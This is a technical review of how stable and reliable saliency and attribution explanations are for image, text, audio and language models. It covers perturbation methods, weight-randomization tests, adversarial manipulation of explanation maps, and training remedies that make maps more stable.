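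An experiment with a tennis ball on a blank background shows the effect of patch size. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, patches of 29 pixels or less gave a blank map, because covering a small part of the ball barely changed the network's output. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, larger patches made the highlighted area grow well beyond the ball. The right patch size depends on the size of the object, which the user may not know in advance.

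Bansal and colleagues also scored LIME's maps by inserting the highest-ranked pixels into a blank image and recording how quickly the network recognised it. The average score varied 130 times as much when they changed the number of segments as when they changed the seed. Changing the seed can still make an individual map misleading, even if the average score stays steady. Random errors in single maps largely cancel in an average over 1,735 images, shrinking by a factor of about 42 if they are independent, while changing the number of segments can shift many scores in the same direction.

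LIME's ability to find the important region can depend on the fill colour. Lindl and colleagues tried eight fill colours, including black and the mean colour of neighbouring segments, on a picture of a plaster that the network classified as "band-aid". LIME did not rank the plaster as the most important segment with any of them. They explain that LIME works poorly when the fill resembles what it replaces, or when the outline of the filled area reveals what was there.

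### Repeating the same explanation

Lindl and colleagues also measured how well repeated runs agree. They explained each of 100 ImageNet photographs ten times, with the same segments but new random copies, and compared how the runs ranked the ten segments with the largest average weights. They scored agreement with Kendall's W, which is 0 if the rankings do not agree at all and 1 if they are identical.

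Ordinary LIME scored 0.889, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.88 between two runs, so the order of the main segments is fairly repeatable. Two variants that fill removed segments with generated image content scored lower. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* introduced LIME-G, which scored 0.723, or an average correlation of about 0.69. Lindl and colleagues' variant, LILI, uses a newer model to fill the removed segments and scored 0.852.

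The invented content probably explains the difference. Ordinary LIME always fills a given segment with the same colour. In the variants, what fills a segment depends on which other segments are missing, so removing the same segment can have a different effect in each copy.

These scores look much better than the SSIM of 0.56 to 0.59 that Bansal and colleagues found. But Kendall's W here covers only the ten strongest segments, whose weights stand out most clearly from the noise, while SSIM covers the whole map, including segments with weights near zero. Both studies also held the segmentation fixed when they changed the random draw, so neither result includes the effect of moving the segment borders.

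In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) found that KernelSHAP was more repeatable than LIME, although the comparison favoured KernelSHAP. Patel used both methods to explain a random forest's predictions of whether 120 people earned more than $50,000 a year, based on 12 features such as age and occupation. The median rank correlation between two runs with different seeds was 0.997 for KernelSHAP and 0.944 for LIME. Age's share of the total attribution changed about five times as much between runs with LIME as with KernelSHAP.

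KernelSHAP ran the model on 60,000 inputs (1,500 combinations of features, each with 40 different sets of replacement values), while LIME used 5,000. Twelve features also have only 4,096 possible combinations, so KernelSHAP could cover a good part of them. It would have neither advantage on a photograph with 50 segments. Patel cites an analysis by Covert and Lee, which found that KernelSHAP's sampling variance at practical sample sizes is large enough that it needs to be explicitly addressed.

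Repeatability also does not show that the fit is good. In Patel's experiment, LIME's linear model typically explained only about 55% of the variation in the forest's output among the altered copies. Using more copies would make its weights more repeatable, but would not remove the error that comes from fitting a linear model to a nonlinear forest.

Patel's remedy is to run the explanation several times on the same input and use the variation as a noise level. When Patel rounded people's ages into a few groups, the LIME score for age changed in all six versions of the experiment, but the change exceeded the noise level in only two.

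### Do these methods pass weight randomization?

Because perturbation-based methods use only a network's outputs, two networks with the same output on every input must get the same map, apart from sampling noise. Lin and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the maps for two networks can differ by at most h times the largest difference between their outputs. Networks with similar outputs therefore get similar maps. The randomization test checks whether different networks get different maps, which this bound does not guarantee.

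Lin and colleagues randomized a network trained on the wine quality dataset layer by layer, using ten random seeds. Similarity to the original scores fell faster for the removal-based methods than for integrated gradients and gradient times input.

The reliability of these explanations is harder to judge for images. *Playing the network backward* also tested LIME and KernelSHAP when it compared trained and randomized networks. The table gives the rank correlation of absolute scores and the correlation of edge directions (HOG) for VGG-16 and ViT-B/16, a transformer.

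| Method | VGG-16, rank | VGG-16, edges | ViT-B/16, rank | ViT-B/16, edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.08 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| Gradient | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.36 |

Both methods respond clearly to the weights when measured by rank correlation, but they seem to fail badly when measured by edge directions. The two measures conflict because every pixel in a segment gets the same score, so the only edges in the map are the segment borders. The algorithm that draws these borders uses only the image, so the maps for the two networks have the same shapes and differ only in colour.

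LIME's rank correlation of about 0.25 is harder to explain. Large segments may get high scores in any network, since covering them changes more pixels. Comparing the maps of several random networks with one another could test this. The ViT-B/16 result should also be treated with some caution, because parts of its attention layers kept their trained weights.

For ResNet-50, the same study reports a similarity of exactly 0, a perfect score, for both methods, but it assigned this value by convention because the correlation was undefined. The randomized network's output no longer depended on the segments, so LIME and KernelSHAP gave every segment the same score. The correlation formula divides by the map's spread, which is zero when all the scores are the same.

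The constant map is still correct, because if removing a segment never changes the output, no segment deserves more credit than another. A method whose map showed a bird for this network would be wrong. The result supports LIME and KernelSHAP in this case, but the 0 should not be ranked against the correlations measured for other methods.

### Inputs unlike the training data

All these methods depend on how the model responds to altered inputs, which may be far from anything in its training data. A photograph with twenty flat patches of colour does not resemble an ordinary photograph. In tabular data, KernelSHAP can combine one person's age with another's education and produce someone who could not exist. Sarpong and Commey list such inputs among the common causes of failure in attribution methods. The model may respond to them differently than to ordinary data, so the explanation can misrepresent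 its normal behaviour.

Filling the holes with plausible content does not always make the altered images more realistic. Lindl and colleagues compared 10,000 real photographs with 50,000 altered ones using the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how differently two sets of images activate an image classifier. A lower distance means the altered images are more like real ones. By this measure, LIME-G's invented content was less realistic than LIME's flat colours, with a distance of 56.5 compared with 30.5. The distance for LILI was 6.7.

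A good filling model can also restore what was removed. When Lindl and colleagues removed a segment containing three rose hips, a few pixels of the fruit remained around the hole, and the filling model used them to draw the rose hips again. Enlarging the hole by a few pixels solved this, but enlarged holes overlap neighbouring segments.

In tabular data, one can limit the replacements for absent features to values that occur together with the remaining features. This keeps the inputs realistic but requires a good estimate of how the features depend on one another. It also weakens the guarantee of Lin and colleagues, because a small change in one feature can change the likely values of the others. The factor g rises from L to L + 2BM, where B is the largest possible output and M measures how fast those likely values change. If the output is a classifier's probability and the inputs are two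 standardized Gaussian features, 2BM is 0 when the features are independent, about 3 when their correlation is 0.9 and about 10 when it is 0.99.

Replacing features only with values that fit the rest of the input also changes what the scores mean. Suppose a model's output is x₁, and x₂ always equals x₁ in the data. If both features average zero, replacing them independently at the input (1, 1) gives Shapley values of (1, 0). Replacing them only with values that fit the remaining feature gives (½, ½), because x₂ alone is enough to predict the output. The second method uses only realistic inputs, but it gives half the credit to a feature that the model ignores.

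## Do the failures also appear in transformers, text and audio?

Most of the tests so far used convolutional networks on photographs. Many newer models are transformers, which split the input into pieces called tokens and use attention layers to combine information across them. A token is a word or part of a word in text, and usually a square patch in an image.

Researchers have found fragile explanations for transformers and for text and audio models. The weight randomization results generalize less consistently, because some faults depend on the type of data and others on the architecture.

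### Scoring words through their embeddings

Words are not numbers, so a network has no derivative with respect to a word. A language model first replaces token i with an embedding, a learned list of d numbers xᵢ₁ to xᵢ_d. Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, give the usual way to turn scores for these numbers into one score per token:

Gradient: Eᵢ = Σⱼ |∂f/∂xᵢⱼ|

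Integrated gradients: Eᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢⱼ − x′ᵢⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢⱼ dα

The baseline x′ is all zeros. A third option is to use the model's attention weights, which record how strongly it draws on each token.

In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) ran top-down randomization on Inception with photographs and on BERT, an early transformer language model, with sentences from film reviews. They used integrated gradients with and without the input multiplier, x − x′.

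On photographs, the maps with the multiplier kept the image's structure after randomization, and their SSIM was about twice that of the maps without it. On text, the median cosine similarity to the original map was close to zero with or without the multiplier. Kokhlikyan and colleagues conclude that explanations are more sensitive to the weights for text than for images.

The comparison changes the data, the architecture and the similarity measure at once. Only rank correlation is reported for both models, and its median is near zero in each. The numerical evidence for a difference is therefore weak, although the image maps still show an outline, which text maps cannot do.

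### What the multiplier adds to a text map

Kokhlikyan and colleagues explain the text result by the sum over the embedding, in which positive and negative scores cancel. A short calculation supports this. Suppose the gradients are independent Gaussian noise. A token's score then averages zero, and its typical size is proportional to the length of its embedding, ‖xᵢ‖. The probability that token a gets a larger absolute score than token b is

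(2/π) · arctan(‖x_a‖ / ‖x_b‖)

The same formula holds for grey pixels, with brightness in place of length, so a pixel ten times as bright as another outranks it with 94% probability. For two tokens with embeddings of length 1.2 and 1.0, the probability that the longer one ranks higher is only 56%. A random network therefore ranks words almost randomly when their embeddings have similar lengths.

This difference comes from the data type, since a vision transformer still takes pixels as input. In *Playing the network backward*, integrated gradients gave similar results on photographs for VGG-16 and the transformer ViT-B/16.

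The fault in guided backpropagation depends on the architecture. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) randomized the weights of three object detectors. One of them, EfficientDet-D0, has no ReLU units, so guided backpropagation returns the plain gradient, and its maps turned to noise. For Faster R-CNN, the guided backpropagation maps stayed more similar to the originals, which they attribute to a checkerboard pattern.

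They conclude that the result depends more on the network than on the explanation method. Their scores come from visually inspecting 15 images, so the evidence is rough, but the point about ReLU follows from the method's definition. It should also apply to BERT and standard vision transformers, because they use a smooth activation called GELU.

*GeoXplain* (2026) applied top-down randomization to Aurora, a weather model with an attention-based decoder. The maps grew less similar to the trained model's maps as more of the model became random, and for every method they collapsed once the encoder and the input layer were random too. The scores shrank towards zero, as they should if the random model's output no longer depended on the weather data.

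### Changing words

A reader can see any change to a text, because even the smallest edit replaces, removes or misspells a word.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, measured how often ordinary edits change which word in a text ranks as most important. They identified the word by occlusion, leaving out one word at a time. The edits were typos, deletions, reordering, synonyms, and translation into German and back. They used 200 texts from each of three datasets.

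| Models | All edits | Word deletion | Synonyms and back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT and RoBERTa | 47% | 83% | about 3% |
| Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, four sizes | 12.5% | 20% | about 2% |

The gap hardly changed when Zhang and colleagues counted only edits that left the predicted class the same. Within the second group, the rate fell from about 15% for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to 8% for the one with 70 billion. The result also holds for LIME, whose top word changed in 74% of 180 BERT cases, compared with 59% for leaving out words.

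The cause of the gap between the groups is unclear because they differ in both architecture and size. BERT and RoBERTa are encoders, which read a whole text at once, while Qwen and Llama are decoders, which generate text token by token. The smallest decoder also has 56 times as many parameters as the larger encoder.

The scoring rule could also favour the decoders. As written, the formula compares the position of the top word, so deleting an earlier word can count as a change even if the top word stays the same. If a model is so confident that leaving out any one word makes no difference, all the words tie and the rule picks the first, which would make the model look perfectly stable. Keeping only cases with the same predicted class doesn't fix either problem.

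Paraphrasing had a modest effect in *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026). The paper's stability score for BERT on film review sentences fell from 0.110 to 0.095, and the scores for RoBERTa and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, also fell.

As with images, edits found by a search change explanations more than ordinary edits do. Ivankay and colleagues searched for word substitutions that changed the explanation as much as possible while keeping the predicted class the same. They tested the gradient, integrated gradients and attention weights on five datasets. All six architectures were vulnerable, including a convolutional network, recurrent networks and transformers.

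After some words in one news item were replaced, the new word scores had a correlation of −0.07 with the original ones, although the model's confidence only fell from 0.99 to 0.97. However, one replacement changed "Rumsfeld" to "Clinton", which made the sentence about a different person, so some change in the explanation is reasonable. In a film review, "excitement" became "arousal" and "power" became "wattage", and the correlation was 0.18. These replacements are closer in meaning, but the wording is odd.

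*Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (2022) criticises the word substitutions found by earlier searches as out of context and easy to detect. It used language models to propose words that fit the sentence, and the resulting changes altered explanations more than the earlier ones had.

When applied to text, LRP also has a limitation that stability tests do not reveal. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) built a task in which one class contains the name "John" and the other has a random word in its place. A model can recognise the second class only by the absence of "John", but LRP can score only words that are present.

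### Do larger vision models give better explanations?

*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, May 2026) compared 11 networks. Nine were convolutional networks from the ResNet and DenseNet families, and two were pretrained vision transformers, ViT-B/16 (86 million parameters) and ViT-L/16 (303 million).

The weight test randomized the weights of ten layers, chosen at random, and compared explanation maps for pictures of pets before and after, using 32 images per training seed. The table gives one minus the absolute correlation between the maps before and after randomization, so higher values mean a larger change. GradientSHAP is similar to integrated gradients but averages over several baselines. Feature permutation swaps patches between images.

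| Method | ResNet-50, from scratch | ResNet-50, pretrained | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Feature permutation | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.88 |

All five methods respond to the weights in transformers. Pretraining changed the ResNet-50's results more than switching from a ResNet-50 trained from scratch to a transformer did. But the columns are not strictly comparable, because ten layers are a larger share of a small network than of a large one. The test also mixes early and late layers, so it could not detect a method that ignores only the late ones.

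Cedro and Chlebus also shuffled the pixels of each image, which destroys the object, and measured the distance between the maps before and after. Most maps changed little by this measure, and for Grad-CAM on both transformers the distance rounded to 0.000. The maps may still have changed, because this distance, like the one Kiourti and colleagues used, depends on the size of the scores.

They judged each map by whether it fell on regions that people had marked, such as the animal or the infected part of a lung. The largest network in a family did best in only 11 of 90 comparisons. Smaller networks matched or beat it in 31, and the other 48 showed no significant difference.

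The scores were low for networks of every size. One of the two measures is the fraction of the map's top n pixels that fall inside the marked region, where n is the number of pixels in that region. A random map would on average score the fraction of the image that the region covers, which is about 0.30 for the pets. The transformers scored between 0.31 and 0.35. On X-rays of collapsed lungs, where the marked region covers 1.4% of the image, all networks scored between 0.01 and 0.03.

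The networks may rely on something outside the marked regions, but these results give no reason to expect larger vision models to fix the explanations.

### Vision-language models

CLIP is a model that embeds images and texts in a shared space. It classifies an image by comparing the embedding of the whole image with the embedding of each possible label. A common explanation method compares the embedding of each image patch with that of the label and highlights the patches that match best.

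In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) searched for small image changes that would move this map to an irrelevant region. They used three CLIP models and photographs from ImageNet, Flickr30k and MS-COCO. In one example, the highlighted area moved from a bench to the wall while the prediction remained "bench".

They measured the overlap of the top patches as the number in both maps divided by the number in either.

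| Photographs | Overlap of top patches, three models |
|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| MS-COCO | 0.56 to 0.61 |
| Flickr30k | 0.73 to 0.87 |

An overlap of 0.45 means that 62% of the top patches stayed the same, and 0.87 means that 93% did. In a separate test of the same three models, the rank correlation over the whole map stayed between 0.77 and 0.84. The maps clearly changed, but these averages do not support the paper's conclusion that explanations "can be arbitrarily manipulated". Angelakis found a similar difference between measures after weight randomization.

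Babadi and Karimipour report that no class probability changed by more than 0.004 on average. This is weaker evidence of an unchanged prediction than it appears, because attacks that changed the predicted class in their comparison moved the probabilities by only 0.001 to 0.006. They do confirm that their method left the class unchanged for the two images in that comparison.

This kind of fragility also has a structural cause. The prediction uses the embedding of the whole image, while the map uses the embeddings of the patches, so one can change without the other. The evidence for other explanation methods is weaker. Babadi and Karimipour show shifted maps from RISE, ScoreCAM (a relative of Grad-CAM) and a gradient-based method, but only as pictures.

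### Audio

In June 2026, Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski tested three detectors of AI-generated songs in *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models*. They explained 100 recordings with Grad-CAM and LRP, which produce heatmaps over time and pitch. They then searched for changes to the recordings that would alter the heatmap but not the detector's verdict. One version of the search allowed only changes that a model of human hearing predicts people cannot hear.

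They ranked the nine combinations of three detectors and three searches by how much the explanation map changed, giving credit only if the detector's decision stayed the same and the audio quality stayed high. A low rank means that the explanation is fragile.

| Detector | Type | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|
| AST | Transformer | 3.00 |
| VGGish | Convolutional | 4.17 |
| SpecTTTra | Attention-based | 7.83 |

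AST was the most fragile, but the other attention-based detector ranked at the opposite end. The ranking therefore doesn't support, as a general rule, Kitłowski and colleagues' conclusion that attention-based models are more vulnerable to having their explanations steered. The ranks also don't show how far the maps moved. And since the score includes audio quality, a detector can rank as robust partly because changing its maps required more audible noise.

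Explanations were also easier to change for dense rock and electronic music than for sparse classical or acoustic music, probably because loud, busy sound hides more noise.

### Large language models

There is very little evidence about current large language models. The weight randomization results for text come from BERT, which has about 110 million parameters, and there seems to be no comparable published test of attribution maps for a leading model. The newest models in the stability results are open models from 2024, such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

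In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) tested their own attribution method, HETA, and nine others. On the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3, HETA's attributions varied least when the researchers added noise to the embeddings, and agreed best between active and passive versions of a sentence. When they varied the settings that control how the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 picks its next word, HETA's average quality scores changed by less than 1%, and those of the other methods by 2.1% to 3.4%. These averages show little about how much any single explanation changed.

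Long outputs are one obstacle to better tests. A classifier needs one map per input, but a model that writes a 500-token answer needs one map per token. Averaging these maps can hide large differences between them. *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (2026) compared attributions to a model's internal features for different tokens of the same answer. Nearby tokens had similar attributions, but the attributions of tokens more than about 10 to 13 tokens apart were no more alike than those of tokens from two different answers to the same prompt.

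A small edit to the prompt can also change the model's answer, so the condition that the prediction stays the same is seldom met exactly. An experimenter can explain the probability of the original answer under both prompts, but the model might not have given that answer to the edited prompt.

Removing tokens can also make a text abnormal for the model being tested. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) measured how often altered news texts were abnormal for Gemma, a language model from Google. It counted a text as abnormal if the model gave it a lower likelihood than 99% of the original texts. Erasing the tokens selected by integrated gradients made 56% of the texts abnormal for the instruction-tuned version of Gemma, and masking them made 98% abnormal. For a version fine-tuned on the task, both figures were at most 2%. When another language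 model wrote replacements instead, the figure was about 6% or less for both versions. A test that deletes words may therefore be reliable for a specialised classifier but misleading for a chatbot.

The weights of many leading models are also closed, so only the developer can compute gradients or run the weight test, which requires randomizing the weights. Outsiders can still leave out words one at a time if the service returns probabilities, but this takes n + 1 queries for a text of n words. Explaining one output token for a 1,000-word prompt and 50 edited copies of it would take about 51,000 queries.

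## What makes explanations more stable, and at what cost?

A small change in an image can greatly change the gradient's direction where the network's output surface curves sharply. Researchers can make the explanation map more stable by smoothing its calculation without changing the network, or by training a network whose output surface curves less. Neither method guarantees a stable map for a particular image, so some researchers instead calculate which parts of the map cannot change when the image changes by up to a given amount.

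### Smoothing only the explanation

Dombrowski and colleagues keep the ReLU network for predictions but compute the explanation map from a copy that replaces every ReLU with softplus. Their bound on how much the map can change is proportional to the softplus parameter β, so a smaller β gives a tighter bound. They found that a β of around 1 worked well. SmoothGrad has a similar effect.

For a single unit, the two remedies are equivalent. The gradient of ReLU(w · x) is w when the unit is on and zero when it is off, so its average over noisy copies is

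w × (share of copies in which the unit is on)

The gradient of the softplus version is

w × 1 / (1 + exp(−β w · x))

where the second factor rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the two expressions are equal if w has length 1 and the noise follows a certain bell-shaped distribution, close to a Gaussian with standard deviation 1.7/β. A smaller β therefore acts like wider noise. The proof does not cover deeper networks, for which they report only that the two kinds of map look alike.

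Lowering the softplus parameter β for a manipulated image returned the map to something like the original for all six explanation methods attacked. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map directly. In 100 such attempts, the resulting maps resembled the attacker's target less than without smoothing, and the changes to the images were at least as visible. SmoothGrad gave about the same protection, but it typically needs 10 to 50 passes through the network, while the softplus version needs one.

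### What a smoothed map describes

Smoothing the explanation costs no accuracy, because the deployed network still makes the predictions. The cost is that the map describes a different function.

For max(x₁, x₂) smoothed with β = 1, the gradient is (0.5025, 0.4975) at (1.00, 0.99) and (0.4975, 0.5025) at (0.99, 1.00). Smoothing reduces the change in gradient between the two points from 1.41 to 0.007. But the deployed function still has a kink, and its gradient at the first point is (1, 0). The smoothed gradient therefore captures only about half of x₁'s effect and attributes almost as much to x₂, which has no effect at that point. The smoothed function also returns 0.99 + log(1 + e^0.01), or 1.69, there, while the original returns 1.00.

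The error also occurs away from the tie. At (1.5, 0.5), the smoothed gradient gives x₂ a weight of 0.27, although x₂ would have to rise by a whole unit before it affected the output. How much smoothing β = 1 causes in a real network depends on the size of the values that reach its units, so a setting that works well in one network needs to be checked before it is used in another.

Mehrpanah and colleagues measured the accuracy of such a smoothed network. They trained a ResNet-50 on Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, and then swapped its activation function. Its maps became almost perfectly stable, but its accuracy fell from 77% to 10%, which is chance level. The accuracy of a ViT-B/16 fell from 67% to 59%. A softplus unit with β = 1 outputs 0.69 when its input is 0, and these offsets can add up from layer to layer, which probably explains part of the loss in accuracy.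 A user who applies the swap only to the explanation keeps the accurate predictions, but the map may come from a network that classifies no better than chance.

Whether smoothing reduces faithfulness depends on which input changes the explanation is meant to describe. Near-equal shares poorly describe how the max function responds to tiny input changes, but they predicted the effect of removing whole features better than the exact gradient did.

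Dombrowski and colleagues observed that gradient maps become more like those from guided backpropagation and LRP when β is small. Those methods respond weakly to the later layers, and smoothed maps may too, although the resemblance does not prove it. *FedXCrop* did find this fault in SmoothGrad, so it would be sensible to run the weight randomization test at the β or noise width one intends to use.

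### Training objectives

Changing the network before deployment avoids the mismatch because the map then describes the network that makes the predictions. This does not help someone who has to explain an existing network.

**Adversarial training** minimises the loss ℓ on the worst input near each training example:

average of max ℓ(x + δ, y), over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Here y is the correct label. The aim is to keep the prediction constant, and any benefit to the map is a side effect.

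**Gradient penalties** add the squared size of the loss gradient, with a weight λ:

average of ℓ(x, y) + λ‖∇ₓℓ(x, y)‖²

An older name for this is double backpropagation, because each training step has to differentiate a gradient. Mehrpanah and colleagues call it explicit curvature regularization. It directly penalises slope, but smaller slopes also mean less curvature in a well-trained classifier, because the curvature of the loss then consists mostly of products of first derivatives.

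**Attribution regularization** penalises changes in the map itself. Its general form is

average of ℓ(x, y) + λ max D(E(x), E(x + δ)), over small δ

where D measures how different the two maps are. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2019) is an early example. Such terms are expensive, because the network has to search for a damaging δ during training, and the search usually involves second derivatives.

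Some evidence suggests that training a network against attacks on its explanation maps is worth the extra effort. In *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) attacked the maps of two small MNIST networks. After the attack, the top quarter of pixels overlapped with the original top quarter by 57.3% for the ordinary network and 58.5% for the one adversarially trained to protect its predictions, so that training barely protected the map. When they trained a network against attacks on the map itself, the overlap rose above 80%.

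### Why robust networks have clearer maps

Adversarially trained networks tend to have gradient maps in which the object is easy to recognise. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, explain this with a linear classifier that decides by the sign of w · x. The smallest change that flips its decision has length

|w · x| / ‖w‖ = ‖x‖ · |cos θ|

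where θ is the angle between the image and the gradient w. Take the image x = (3, 4). With w = (1, 0), a change of length 3 flips the decision. With w = (0.6, 0.8), it takes a change of length 5, the most that any w can achieve, and the gradient is then a scaled copy of the image.

In this linear case, robustness and alignment with the image are the same quantity. Bias terms and nonlinearity weaken the link in a neural network. Etmann and colleagues trained 16 networks on MNIST and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, using gradient penalties of different strengths. Median alignment rose with median robustness on ImageNet, while on MNIST it rose and then levelled off. They found that the relation held on average and was stronger in more linear networks.

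A gradient map that resembles the image looks much like a guided backpropagation map, but the resemblance has a different cause. The gradient map is exact, and the network does respond to the pixels it highlights. Etmann and colleagues also warn against equating alignment with interpretability. For example, a black MNIST pixel adds nothing to the product of image and map, even if the map correctly scores the absence of a stroke there.

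Adversarial training also makes maps sparse, with most of the credit on few pixels. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, trace this to the limit |δᵢ| ≤ ε. Under that limit, the most harmful small change moves every pixel value by ε in the direction of its derivative's sign, and shifts the score by about

ε · Σᵢ |∂f/∂xᵢ|

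Training against it therefore works like a penalty on the sum of the absolute derivatives, and such penalties favour solutions with many zeros.

Suppose two features carry the same signal s, with x₁ = 1.1s and x₂ = s, and a linear classifier must output s. Of all the weights that do this, (0.91, 0) has the smallest sum of absolute values, while (0.50, 0.45) has the smallest sum of squares. Adversarial training would push towards the first and a gradient penalty towards the second. Each resulting explanation map is accurate for its own network. But a score of zero for x₂ means only that this network does not use it, since x₂ is almost as informative as x₁.

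Lunk and colleagues prove their result for two-layer ReLU networks with two classes, as the amount of data and the number of units grow and ε shrinks to zero. They analyze a training problem that matches adversarial training exactly only for certain loss functions. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, solving this problem and adversarial training gave very similar results.

### Stability relative to the output

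Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, report that adversarial training improves one kind of stability and worsens another. When they added Gaussian noise to images, the saliency maps of adversarially trained networks changed less than those of ordinary networks, as measured by SSIM. But adversarial training also raised the ratio of the map's relative change to the change in the class scores. This ratio is called relative output stability, and a higher value means the map is less stable.

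Their remedy is to blur the network's internal feature maps. After the first block of layers, they insert a step that adds a blurred version of the feature maps to the originals:

A + C(G(A))

Here A is the set of feature maps, G is a Gaussian blur over neighbouring positions, and C is a learned mixing of the channels. The network includes this step throughout adversarial training and when deployed. The table gives results for the plain gradient.

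| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST, accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Fashion MNIST, relative output stability | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-10, relative output stability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Imagenette, accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| Imagenette, relative output stability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

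The blur clearly helped on Fashion MNIST but hardly at all on CIFAR-10. On all three datasets, the ordinary network still had the best relative output stability. The loss of accuracy was much larger than either effect, at 10 percentage points on the two small datasets and 25 or more on Imagenette. In return, the networks withstood attacks on their predictions far better. Adversarial training raised accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images from 4.8% to 54.3%.

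The worsening may come partly from the measure, which divides the change in the map by the change in the class scores. Adversarial training makes the class scores less sensitive. If it cut the change in the map by 20% and the change in the class scores by 30%, the map would be more stable, yet the ratio would rise by 14%. The measure also divides by each pixel's original score in the map, and a sparse map has many pixel scores near zero, which can inflate the result. I would therefore not read these figures as showing that the maps fluctuate more.

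Faithfulness did not fall much. Bhusal and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring pixels with values estimated from their surroundings and measured how far performance dropped. For the plain gradient on CIFAR-10, the faithfulness score was 0.20 for the ordinary network, 0.23 after adversarial training and 0.24 with the blur. For integrated gradients on Fashion MNIST, it fell from 0.32 to 0.31 after adversarial training and to 0.28 with the blur. Because these scores come from different networks, some of the differences may reflect how well each network tolerates missing pixels.

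They also showed gradient maps for 20 images to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision, without naming the network behind each map. The students rated, from 1 to 5, whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision. The averages were 2.08 for the ordinary network, 2.99 for the adversarially trained one and 3.33 for the one with the blur. The averages for trust in the classification were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14. The clearer maps persuaded students to put more trust in the two networks that were about 10 points less accurate on those datasets, so the higher ratings are not evidence that the trust was deserved.

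### Stable maps from a large learning rate

In May 2026, Mehrpanah and colleagues reported that ordinary stochastic gradient descent can produce stable gradient maps without any extra term if the learning rate η, which sets the size of each training step, is large.

Suppose the loss near a minimum is hw²/2 for a single weight w, where h is the curvature. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η turns w into (1 − ηh)w. If h is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last, so training cannot settle there. This limit on the curvature is 20 for a learning rate of 0.1 and 200 for a rate of 0.01.

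This curvature concerns the weights, whereas the stability of a map concerns the pixels. The two are linked because a pixel enters the network only through its product with a weight. For a fully connected first layer with weight matrix W and a class score z,

‖∂z/∂x‖ ≤ (‖W‖ / ‖x‖) · ‖∂z/∂W‖

A score that responds weakly to the first layer's weights must therefore also respond weakly to the pixels, unless the weights are large. Mehrpanah and colleagues combine bounds of this kind across layers. Their conclusion holds on average and near the end of training. It assumes that the factor linking the two sensitivities does not change in a way that undermines the conclusion as the learning rate grows, which they confirmed in a small MNIST network. The theory does not cover adaptive optimizers, which adjust the step size for each weight.

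They compared the remedies on Imagenette by searching for the small change that most altered each gradient map. Their sensitivity score is essentially 2 sin(α/2), where α is the angle between the maps before and after the change, so 0.61 means about 36 degrees and 0.10 about 6. Sharpness-aware minimization, one of the methods in the table, trains the network to keep its loss low under the worst small change in the weights.

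| Training | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ViT-B/16 sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, moderate learning rate | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Smooth activation from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Gradient penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Sharpness-aware minimization | 79% | 0.30 | 66% | 0.10 |
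| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |

The large learning rate did about as well as the gradient penalty, which made training roughly four times slower. It also required no other changes to the settings, except that the transformer's final layer needed a learning rate one-tenth of that used for the rest of the network to keep training from diverging.

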